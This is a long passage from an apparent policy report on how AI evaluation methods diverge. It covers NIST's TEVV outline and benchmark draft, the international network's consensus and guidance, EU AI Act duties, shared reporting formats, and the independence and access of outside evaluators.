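The participants in these exercises were all government institutes with a common aim and relied mostly on public benchmarks, so they were about as similar as evaluators from different countries are likely to be. There was still an unintended gap of 6.5 points between their mathematics scores and a deliberate one of 9.4 points between their reading scores. It makes sense for a regulator who receives conflicting results from two laboratories to compare their code and prompts before concluding that they belong to different schools.

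Accidental differences disappear once evaluators share their code and find the cause. Differences over how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities, or what counts as a pass, remain even when everybody understands them, because they depend on what the evaluator wants to know. Many disagreements between schools are of this second kind, and they can arise within a single institute if its staff use the same results for two purposes.

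In the Intercode results, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. A dangerous-capability evaluator would count those tasks as solved, while a strict test engineer would count them as failed. This choice of rule alone changes the first model's score by 57 percentage points and the second's by 49.

These are the two most extreme rules, and an average over attempts would fall between them. The comparison with the pilot is also rough, because the models and tasks were different. Properly measuring how much disagreement lies between schools would require giving one model to at least two teams from each school and comparing the variation between schools with the variation within them. The Network's exercises weren't designed for this, since the institutes were trying to agree on a common method.

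## Standards drafts and official guidance: what was agreed and what was left out

Since 2025, several public bodies have tried to write down a common method. NIST has drafted a general framework for testing AI and separate advice on benchmarks, and the Network has published guidance for outside evaluators. The EU has made evaluation a legal duty and left most of the details to a code of practice. These documents agree a good deal on how to plan, record and report an evaluation, but they settle much less about how hard evaluators should try to elicit a model's abilities, or what result is good enough.

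### NIST's outline for a TEVV standard

NIST started its zero drafts project in March 2025 because, it said, people wanted AI standards quickly but also wanted a much wider range of experts to help write them. It is hard to do both, and standards committees can take years to negotiate a text. NIST planned to consult widely first and then give a committee a thorough draft to work from.

NIST chose two topics for the pilot: testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and public documentation of models and datasets. It published the TEVV outline in July 2025 and took comments until 12 September. The planned standard would define the four terms in TEVV and describe how an organisation turns its objectives into requirements and what evaluators should document.

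The standard would not prescribe evaluation methods. NIST explains that "the field is developing too rapidly" for that, and moves the methods to an appendix that it expects to be incomplete. Under such a standard, the company with the billing software would have to write down what it wants from its bug-fixing assistant, explain why its test measures that, and report how uncertain the result is. It would not have to run 299 trials or draw them from last year's bug reports, so two companies could comply in full and still produce results that nobody could compare.

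There are good reasons to leave benchmarks and methods out of a framework. If NIST had named benchmarks in 2025, it could easily have included GPQA Diamond, which Artificial Analysis dropped a year later because leading models had saturated it. But a framework without methods postpones the questions on which the schools differ most, such as how much elicitation is enough.

The vocabulary may be the more useful part. NIST notes that people in AI use "red teaming" in ways that conflict with one another and with usage in other fields. It wants AI terms to match those used in areas such as medical care and nuclear energy as closely as possible. For a hospital buying a diagnostic system, "validation" would then mean the same thing in the AI supplier's report as in the paperwork for its other equipment.

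### Comments on the outline

Hugging Face (2025), a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected that NIST had treated TEVV as the whole of evaluation. It said the standard should cover five other approaches: benchmarking, safety evaluations, construct-oriented measurement, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. With TEVV, these are the same six groups that Burden and colleagues found, and Hugging Face links to their paper. The letter therefore shows that the classification had reached people who try to influence standards, but it is not independent evidence that the field divides this way.

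NIST could answer part of the objection with its definition of evaluation, which covers any documented method of determining how far something meets documented criteria. Comparing suppliers to find the best one, which is one of NIST's own examples, fits that definition, and so does testing a model against a danger threshold. Hugging Face has a point about exploratory research, which fits the definition badly because researchers who want to find out how a model behaves often have no criterion to check it against.

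The letter also asked for a section on measurement science, including concepts such as construct validity from psychology and the social sciences. NIST was closer to this view than the letter suggests. It had already planned to discuss validity, reliability and sampling, and it noted that many evaluators borrow methods from psychology to cope with complex systems.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support, focused mainly on general-purpose models in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). It compared them with a classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Nobody can formally verify the classifier, but its inputs and outputs are narrow in range and experts understand its risks, so writing requirements for it is fairly straightforward. Developers of a general-purpose model, however, don't know in advance which capabilities and risks to test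 for.

The Forum therefore asked NIST for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, based on what developers already do under their own safety policies. This would bring dangerous-capability evaluation, including detailed threat models, into a standard that otherwise follows the TEVV tradition. The Forum wanted the appendix to extend, not replace, the existing ISO and IEC standards. Its members would benefit if their practices became the standard, though that doesn't make the practices wrong.

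The Forum recommends that evaluators often measure marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other AI systems and non-AI tools. This proposal needs more caution, because if the comparison includes competitors' latest models, small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, as they can when developers compare each model with its predecessor.

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised NIST for not mandating methods but asked it to make adversarial evaluation a core step for high-risk systems. In adversarial evaluation, testers deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) made the same request. All eight of the Chamber's recommendations also appear in TechNet's letter, some in nearly the same words, so the two letters amount to little more than one independent response.

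Both also asked NIST to separate assurance from adversarial testing, which may be the most useful suggestion in the comments. TechNet describes assurance as verifying that a system meets its stated requirements, and adversarial discovery as looking for unknown flaws. If the billing company's assistant handles a random sample of bug reports without error, that is evidence about how often it fails. Readers can conclude little from a red team finding no flaws unless they know who was on the team and what it tried.

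### The route through ISO and IEC

When the zero draft is ready, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI can then propose it to SC 42 as a new project. Either committee could reject the draft. If SC 42 accepted it, members from many countries would renegotiate the text.

The draft is still far from that point. On 30 July 2026, a year after the outline appeared, NIST's project page listed TEVV as a "draft outline". Dunietz, who leads the NIST group that works on AI standards and guidelines, wrote in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST was working on concrete text based on its outlines and the comments.

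Documentation, the other topic in the pilot, has moved faster. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that NIST published a full draft on it in July 2026, the first document to come out of the project. For TEVV, even the vocabulary was still unsettled in August, when NIST released its TEVV-Athlon framework. The first item on the framework's list of questions was how to define and use the terms testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

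SC 42 would have earlier work to build on. NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO's standard on quality management, and based the structure of its outline partly on an ISO, IEC and IEEE standard for software testing. ISO and IEC published a technical report on testing AI-based systems in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. SC 42 later began a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, with parts including one on verification and validation and one on red teaming. Most of the series was still in development in 2025.

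NIST intends its framework to sit above such standards and help people apply them. With this arrangement, a committee can revise a part on red teaming without reopening the definitions. It works only if the working groups use the same definitions, which is a reason to settle the vocabulary early.

### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

CAISI made more progress on a narrower subject. Its draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models and draws on the centre's experience of testing leading models with American developers. NIST released it on 30 January 2026, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI.

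The draft divides evaluation into three stages. In the first, the evaluator defines an objective and selects benchmarks that suit it. For example, an insurer that wants a model to answer customers' questions would have to explain why law exams are relevant. In the second stage, the evaluator designs the protocol, runs the tests and looks for bugs. The third covers statistical analysis and reporting, including how to qualify claims so that readers don't infer too much from a score.

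CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective. It chose them because they are common and useful to organisations that are short of time, money or expertise. It also promised further voluntary guidelines on other kinds of evaluation.

#### Accuracy and dependability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too little attention to how dependably a system performs. The Princeton researchers studied 14 leading models over more than 500 benchmark runs. They found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but dependability improved only marginally. The same agent often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and rewording a request without changing its meaning could make it fail.

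An average score doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time. Suppose two models each solve 70 of 100 tasks in a single run. The first always fails the same 30, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any given task. If an evaluator runs the test five times, both still average about 70%, but the first model solves 70 tasks in all five runs and the second only about 17. A company could avoid using the first model for the tasks it fails, but couldn't do this with the second because it fails different tasks each time.

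The researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of trials as a setting to balance against cost. They also want evaluators to vary the wording of prompts, the format of data and the condition of the tools. Five runs under normal conditions and five under each variation would add up to 20 runs per task. That is reasonable for an agent that will issue refunds without supervision, but hard to justify for a first comparison of a dozen models.

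Their evidence comes from a limited set of benchmarks, and they call it preliminary. They also recommend their own framework, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. In effect, they want to add test engineers' concerns to a document about benchmarks. The example of the two models holds even if one rejects the framework, and once evaluators had done the runs, reporting each result separately would take almost no extra work.

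#### Discrimination

Civil rights groups made a different objection. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations argued in the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that the draft gives too little help with testing for discrimination. NFHA had tried out the guidance by testing whether several language models steered home buyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decision comes in the first stage, when an evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who doesn't look for discrimination from the start can follow every later step correctly and still miss it.

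This is a question about propensity, but CAISI's draft is mainly about capability. A model may be able to find suitable houses for every buyer and still recommend different areas to people of different races. NFHA asked NIST to have evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently because of a protected characteristic, and whether its outputs put a protected group at a disadvantage overall.

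The letter gives no figures from the housing tests, so readers can't judge how common the steering was. It also includes requests for NIST to "require" certain tests and make monitoring after release mandatory, which voluntary guidance can't do without a law or a contract.

NFHA's practical advice is easier to adopt. It found that checking the raw data by hand revealed invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. It also warned that an evaluation can stop working if a company withdraws the language model used as the judge.

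The comment period closed on 31 March 2026. CAISI doesn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell how typical these two letters are. The Network cited the initial draft of AI 800-2 in its own guidance in July, which suggests that no final version existed yet.

### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

The Network's members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025. Two months later, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points the members agreed on.

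| Point | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what the evaluation is for before developing or running it |
| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices so that others could repeat the work |
| Settings that fit the purpose | Test best-case performance or performance in expected use, depending on the objective |
| Quality assurance | Check results for serious problems, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget |
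| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation on its own, including how much elicitation it involved |
| Clear headline findings | Make the main results understandable to non-specialists |
| Validity | Estimate uncertainty and design tests with real conditions in mind |
| Languages and cultures | Consider how performance and safeguards vary between them |

Members of any of the four schools could accept nearly all of these points, but many benchmark designers would have to change their habits to estimate uncertainty properly. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used statistical methods to compare models.

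Only the third point directly addresses a dispute between the schools. The members agreed that testing a model's best performance and testing its ordinary performance are both legitimate, and that the evaluator's objective should decide which to use.

It is also unclear how independent the ten members' agreement was. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus" and says that it reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including AI 800-2, and that CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the Network. NIST describes the agreement as covering automated evaluations, while UK AISI writes about evaluations in general, so members could remember agreeing to somewhat different things.

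The discussions also produced five questions without an agreed answer:

- whether evaluations should use risk models
- what evaluators with limited money and time should prioritise
- which information they should share and which they should keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems as well as models

The question about risk models comes closest to a disagreement between schools. A risk model is a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm, much like the threat models of dangerous-capability evaluators. Supporters value risk models because they tie tests to concrete scenarios. Some participants replied that many evaluations, such as those on public benchmarks, don't measure risk. Someone comparing translation software has no need for a risk model, so a rule requiring one for every evaluation would make no sense. But an evaluator who tests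 a model's knowledge of viruses without a risk model would struggle to say what the score means.

By July 2026, individual members had published papers on three of the questions. According to AISI, Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems and Canada's about what to share. The French institute's paper, on priorities, recommends starting with the decision the work will inform and asking which results would change it, then running light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Each paper gives the views of a single institute, and AISI lists none on risk models or report templates.

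### The Network's best-practice document

The Network completed its first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document is for third-party evaluators (those outside the company that developed the model) who run existing automated tests.

The main compromise, on comparability, separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators judge them. The Network says evaluators should judge every model's answers by the same criteria, with the same graders, but can vary the prompts and other settings if they want to know what each model can do.

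This distinction is sensible because varying the prompts can make a comparison fairer, while a grader who is stricter with one model than with another spoils any comparison, whatever its purpose.

In the 2024 pilot exercise, the rule would have caught a difference in how the institutes' software extracted final answers, which was one source of the accidental gap in the mathematics scores. It would have allowed the 9.4-point gap in the reading scores, where the institutes deliberately chose different prompts, as long as they explained why.

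The rule also leaves evaluators to choose how to combine several attempts at the same task. Suppose a model solves a task once in five attempts. It scores 100% if one success is enough, 20% if the evaluator takes an average, and zero if most attempts have to succeed. The Network asks evaluators to pick the method that suits what they want to measure and to document it, so two institutes could both follow the guidance and publish scores of 100% and zero for the same five attempts.

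The compromise depends partly on a broad definition of elicitation. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities usually use the word to mean searching for the best a model can do. The Network uses it to mean bringing out whatever level of performance suits the evaluation, including performance in ordinary use. NIST calls the same work "performance optimisation" in AI 800-2. An evaluator who reports having "elicited" a model's capabilities may therefore not have looked for the maximum.

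#### Separate items for tuning and testing

The guidance is much more specific about how to tune a prompt. Evaluators should adjust their prompts and settings on one set of items, then report results from another set they haven't looked at, much as METR does. The Network calls skipping this step one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark's items for tuning and the other 20% to 30% for the final test. Keeping the two sets separate guards against a score inflated by tuning, but it makes the result less precise. An evaluator with a 500-item benchmark would have 100 to 150 items left for the final test. If the model gets half of them right, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 8 to 10 percentage points. An evaluator who does no tuning can use all 500 items, which reduces the margin to about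 4 points. The Network notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need so large a share of its items for tuning.

#### What the document leaves out

The Network lists many subjects that it doesn't cover. Most of the examples in the table come from assessments already mentioned.

| Left out | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming and tests of safeguards | Attacking a system to find its weaknesses | Trying to break the guardrails of NIST's travel planner |
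| Agentic evaluations | Setting long tasks that need tools | AISI's simulated network attack |
| Expert assessment | Having specialists judge whether a model works at a professional level | Virologists reviewing a model's laboratory advice |
| Propensity evaluations | Measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way | NFHA's housing tests |
| Human uplift studies | Comparing people who have a model with people who don't | The laboratory trial with novices |
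| Designing new tests | Writing the tasks and scoring rules | Building FrontierMath |
| Interpreting results | Deciding what a score means | Judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold |

The Network kept the scope narrow because automated tests are cheap to run on many models and new evaluators will probably start with them. It refers readers to other sources for some of the topics it left out, including a METR protocol for testing agents, and may cover more in future documents. After Seoul, its members planned to work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

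Even so, only the first of the Network's three joint exercises falls clearly within the document's scope. The second tested safeguards in ten languages, and the third tested agents. Most of the strongest evidence about dangerous capabilities also falls outside that scope, including the simulated attacks and METR's time horizons. The guidance is most useful to benchmark researchers, while dangerous-capability evaluators can use it mainly for their question-and-answer tests.

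The Network warns that evaluators who have software grade the answers tend to measure whatever software can grade, even if they wanted to know something else. It therefore tells them to treat automation as a deliberate choice and to compare a sample of the automated grades with human ones. In the agent exercise, the automated judges had disagreed with people in at least 15% of cases in every language.

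Of the omissions, the lack of guidance on interpreting results has the largest consequences for people who have to act on them. An evaluator can follow every step and report that a model scored 62%, but get no help deciding whether that score is a reason to delay a release. NIST's AI 800-2 goes a little further because its third stage covers analysis and qualified claims, but a decision to release a model also depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept.

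### Two kinds of evaluation in EU law

The EU's AI Act binds developers, unlike the guidance from NIST and the Network, so a loose use of "evaluation" matters more there. Burden and colleagues noticed that the Act uses the word in two senses, which correspond roughly to Articles 51 and 55 and call for different kinds of evidence.

Article 51 determines which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. This requires comparing models, as benchmark researchers do, and the article mentions benchmarks among the suitable tools. The result may depend on who chooses the benchmarks, as the conflicting estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest.

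The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. Officials can apply this rule without testing the model or agreeing on how to measure capability. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods and data can produce a more capable model from the same amount.

Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including through adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. This is close to a dangerous-capability evaluation. A top score on a general benchmark therefore provides almost no evidence of compliance with Article 55, although it is evidence under Article 51.

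Article 55 calls for standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, but committees take years to standardise a protocol, and by then it may no longer be current. Neither NIST's outline nor the Network's guidance would provide such a protocol, because NIST avoids prescribing methods and the Network leaves out adversarial testing.

For now, developers can rely on the EU's code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. The validity and reproducibility requirements the Network mentions are in Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter.

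A result has internal validity if it is true of the test itself and doesn't come from a faulty set-up. Singapore's first mathematics score in the 2024 pilot lacked this because the set-up was faulty. External validity means that a result also holds outside the test, and AISI's first network simulations had limited external validity for well-defended companies. An evaluation is reproducible if someone else gets consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

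It is hard to achieve all three at once. An evaluator who fixes every prompt and scores the answers by software can get a result that others can repeat exactly. Letting ordinary people use the model for eight weeks, as the biologists did, comes closer to real conditions, but another team with different volunteers might get a different result. The requirements set these aims but don't specify how much of one a developer may give up for another.

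The code is stricter than the Network on elicitation. The Network lets an evaluator choose between measuring best-case and ordinary performance. A developer that has signed the code must try to get as much out of a model as the relevant attackers could, and should also test it with the tools and harness expected in its use.

Under the AI Act, developers can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55 until a European harmonised standard replaces it. After that, authorities will presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the duties it covers.

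## Shared reporting formats and rules for outside evaluators

While standards committees deliberate, several groups are trying to coordinate without first agreeing on how to evaluate a model. Some have designed common formats for reporting results, so that readers can at least see how two evaluations differ. Others are writing rules on who may evaluate a model and on what terms.

### Three formats for different readers

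*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format for recording any test result and a public database of these records. Each record shows who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. An optional file adds the prompt, answer and score for every item. Evaluators also record whether higher scores are better or worse, since 0.31 is a poor score on a coding test but may be a good one on a test for toxic language.

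Few fields are required, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include older results that would fail a strict standard. If two records conflict, the database keeps both. The format suits benchmark researchers, and also psychometricians when the item file exists. In one demonstration, Batzner and colleagues fitted an item response model to three datasets and concluded that GPQA Diamond might quickly go from hard to saturated, which has since happened.

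*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines results from this database with descriptions of the models and benchmarks. Each card shows whether anyone could rerun the test, how many of 28 fields the benchmark's documentation covers, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether other reports disagree. Rerunning a simple test requires at least the temperature and the limit on answer length. Rerunning a test of an agent also requires the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. Researchers can see which settings are missing, and officials can read a summary in plain language.

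The cards are useful to buyers and regulators who have to interpret benchmark scores. They don't include grades, but Ghosh and colleagues worry that developers might still present a completed card as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting format for dangerous-capability evaluations. It lists 28 criteria for describing benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in the reports that developers publish with new models.

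| Category | What a developer should report, for example |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test and grading | The number of items, and how far the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the active safeguards and the techniques used |
| Performance | The average or highest score, its uncertainty and the number of runs |
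| Baseline | How human experts did, and how the evaluators recruited them |
| Interpretation | What would refute the conclusions, and how long staff had to study the results before release |

None of the three formats suits test engineers well, since they would want the requirement, the conditions sampled and a pass or fail result. STREAM comes closest, because a result that rules out a danger is much like a pass. The company with the billing software could use Evaluation Cards to draw up a shortlist, but it would have to design its own acceptance report.

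### How much published results leave out

Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats and calculated how often each included the information they wanted. Weighting the formats equally, they found that all records included the model's name, but only 23% included the temperature or the limit on answer length, and 3% included the number of parameters. Ghosh and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

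These two surveys overlap because they draw on the same database, and many of its records come from leaderboards and papers that volunteers converted into the common format. If a developer mentioned the temperature in a footnote and the converter missed it, the survey counts it as missing. Some reasoning models don't let outside users set a temperature at all. The figure for developers may therefore make them look more secretive than they are. Still, people comparing thousands of results can make little use of information that software can't find.

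Outsiders rarely check a score by repeating the test. Ghosh and colleagues found only 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of these, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They did not adjust the threshold for chance, which can produce a gap of that size on a short benchmark, but some gaps are much larger. When three organisations tested GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its scores ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

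Dangerous-capability reports had different gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025. All three had helped write STREAM, though they invited the companies to challenge their judgements. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. OpenAI's best-documented test of o3 met 11 of 20 at least partly, Anthropic's best for Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google's best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19.

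No report gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or the conditions that would refute its conclusions. These reports predate STREAM, so newer ones may be better.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that the model had improved but not how worrying the improvement was. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

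The version of the test also matters when evaluators compare two models. OpenAI tested o3 and the older o1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Both models scored 59% when each question had a single correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had them identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. OpenAI stated which format it had used, but SecureBio hadn't yet published the format it recommended, so readers had no warning that the easier one might hide a difference.

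### Two scores for Llama 3.2

Ghosh and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For a model they call Llama 3.2, Hugging Face reported 20.9% and another organisation, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Readers would need several pieces of information to compare the two scores.

| Information needed | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model size | Meta released Llama 3.2 in four sizes, from 1 to 90 billion parameters |
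| Harness and prompt | In two harnesses, an older model, LLaMA 65B, scored 48.8% and 63.7% on MMLU |
| Limit on answer length | A model gets no credit if the limit cuts it off before its final answer |
| Questions used | One organisation may have run only a subset |
| Scale | If 20.9% is a score after subtracting the effect of guessing among ten options, the raw score was 28.8% |
| Temperature | Answers vary more between runs at a higher temperature |

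Size could explain most of a 41-point gap. If both organisations tested the same size, the next things to check are the harness and the answer limit, since the choice of scale accounts for only about eight points.

A missing field sometimes prevents a comparison that would otherwise be easy. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, comes from dividing the model's total error by the length of the text:

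perplexity = exp(total error / length)

Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 when the total error is averaged over tokens and 8.79 when the same error is averaged over words. Readers can convert one figure into the other if they know which formula each evaluator used and that this text has about 1.28 tokens per word.

Complete records would show why LLaMA 65B scored differently in two evaluation harnesses, but not what it would have scored in a third. Common reporting formats therefore prevent many false comparisons without making all results comparable.

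### What to publish and what to withhold

The item file is often the most useful part of a record, but many evaluators don't want to release it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing it because psychometric methods depend on it and it helps researchers notice saturation and contamination early.

Item data also reveal errors that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 public benchmarks and compared the answers with the official ones. In one benchmark, the official run had recorded empty answers for one model and scored them as zero. In another, the same instructions had selected different test questions because a software change had reordered the rows. The averages alone would have shown that some scores differed, but not why.

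SecureBio has good reasons to withhold details of its tests. It gives developers only summary statistics from its private tests, so that they can't identify particular tasks and train for them. It doesn't share the solutions, and it keeps some tasks hidden from all outsiders. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the hidden ones, the shared tasks may have leaked. The tests also touch on biological weapons, so some of the content could help criminals.

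Part of this conflict is avoidable, since item response theory needs only a table showing which questions each system got right, and evaluators can publish that without the questions themselves. Demand scales like ADeLe's are harder to use this way because someone has to read every question to rate it, though the test's owner could do the rating and publish only the ratings. Neither approach lets outsiders check whether the questions are good.

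*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of the country's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators always report their purpose, methods, model settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. It says they should withhold dangerous test content, techniques for getting around safeguards, and at least some of the test items. Instead of publishing a dangerous dataset, they can describe how they built and checked it, and perhaps add invented examples.

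How much evaluators disclose would depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the results, while governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive details under controls. Developers might receive detailed findings, including weaknesses they need to fix, such as a broken safeguard. SecureBio's limits on what developers receive make sense for test answers, which developers could use to raise their models' scores.

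The institute does not specify how many items to hold back. It notes that developers can generate new training data from released questions, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share to reduce contamination substantially. Evaluators who do so will publish less than psychometricians want.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) had already proposed three similar tiers for biological evaluations, but under its approach evaluators share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this is safe. The Canadian institute instead starts from maximum transparency and asks evaluators to justify what they withhold. The two rules give the same result in obvious cases, such as instructions for making a weapon. When nobody knows whether a detail is dangerous, the Forum would keep it private, while the Canadian institute would favour publishing it.

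McCaslin and colleagues offer a practical way to handle sensitive details. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes that body's statement in its own report. Readers then have to trust that body, so it matters which bodies qualify and who pays them.

### Who counts as an evaluator

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI evaluators in autumn 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. SB 813 establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful developers should have to let evaluators work inside their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

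So California made rules for evaluators before deciding what an audit has to involve. A state can register evaluators without choosing between methods. To judge whether an audit is adequate, however, it must decide, for example, how hard the evaluator should try to elicit dangerous capabilities.

Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Finland's foreign ministry. NPR reports that six American companies promised at the White House in September to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That promise is voluntary, but the Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a legal requirement.

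A precise legal definition also has a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. His group's guidelines also call for a wide range of expertise, from cybersecurity to mental health, and for audits of the incentives inside AI companies, which is more than most small evaluators could cover.

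Evaluators in the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, have developed their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation. SecureBio helped write the standard and says it complies by asking for a version of the model without safety filters, disclosing its funding and never accepting money that depends on the results. Developers may mark confidential business information in SecureBio's reports for redaction, but they can't remove unfavourable findings.

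Evaluators from any of the four schools could accept these conditions, because AEF-1's main requirements concern access, independence and disclosure. For the same reason, an evaluator could meet every condition and still run a poor test. AEF-1 also gives its members little leverage. When OpenAI gave SecureBio too little time with Astra, the standard led SecureBio to disclose the shortfall but gave it no way to get more time.

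The largest developers are planning their own standards body. OpenAI said in September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are modelling it on FINRA, the American financial industry's self-regulator, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed sources who say that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. That would leave out an important part of the FINRA model, because FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency.

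### Who pays evaluators and who lets them in

Outside evaluators often depend on developers for money and nearly always for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on the new laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Developers don't have to threaten anyone, since evaluators know that a harsh report could end their access.

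Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

A common fund would reduce the financial pressure on evaluators, but they would still depend on developers for access. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products, but it discloses that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Someone other than the developer would also have to decide which evaluators get access.

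In a letter, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. Having several evaluators helps only if all of them publish what they find. Otherwise a developer could quote the most favourable report, much as bond sellers chose the most favourable rating.

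Developers have begun to offer deeper access on their own terms. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies use third-party assessments "where appropriate", for example to confirm their safety claims. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. Such access could fix much of the under-elicitation that comes from short tests through a public interface. But Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, and NPR found that neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

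Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to feel free to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says it is committed to working with outside assessors. Either way, the dispute could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators.

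Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks only the law can change the balance of power, by requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be. Evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, according to Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models. A legal right to a minimum amount of time and access would help evaluators whichever approach they use. It would also make it harder for developers to comply in name only than a rule that required only a report.

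## Whether the divergence causes the delay

The claim that divergence delays standards means that evaluators would have them sooner if the four schools used the same words, tested the same things under the same conditions and agreed on what counts as good enough. Showing that the schools differ and that standards are missing doesn't prove this, because something else, such as rapid change in the models, could cause both. Divergence could cause delay in four ways, each with a prediction that can be checked against the record.

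### Words with several meanings

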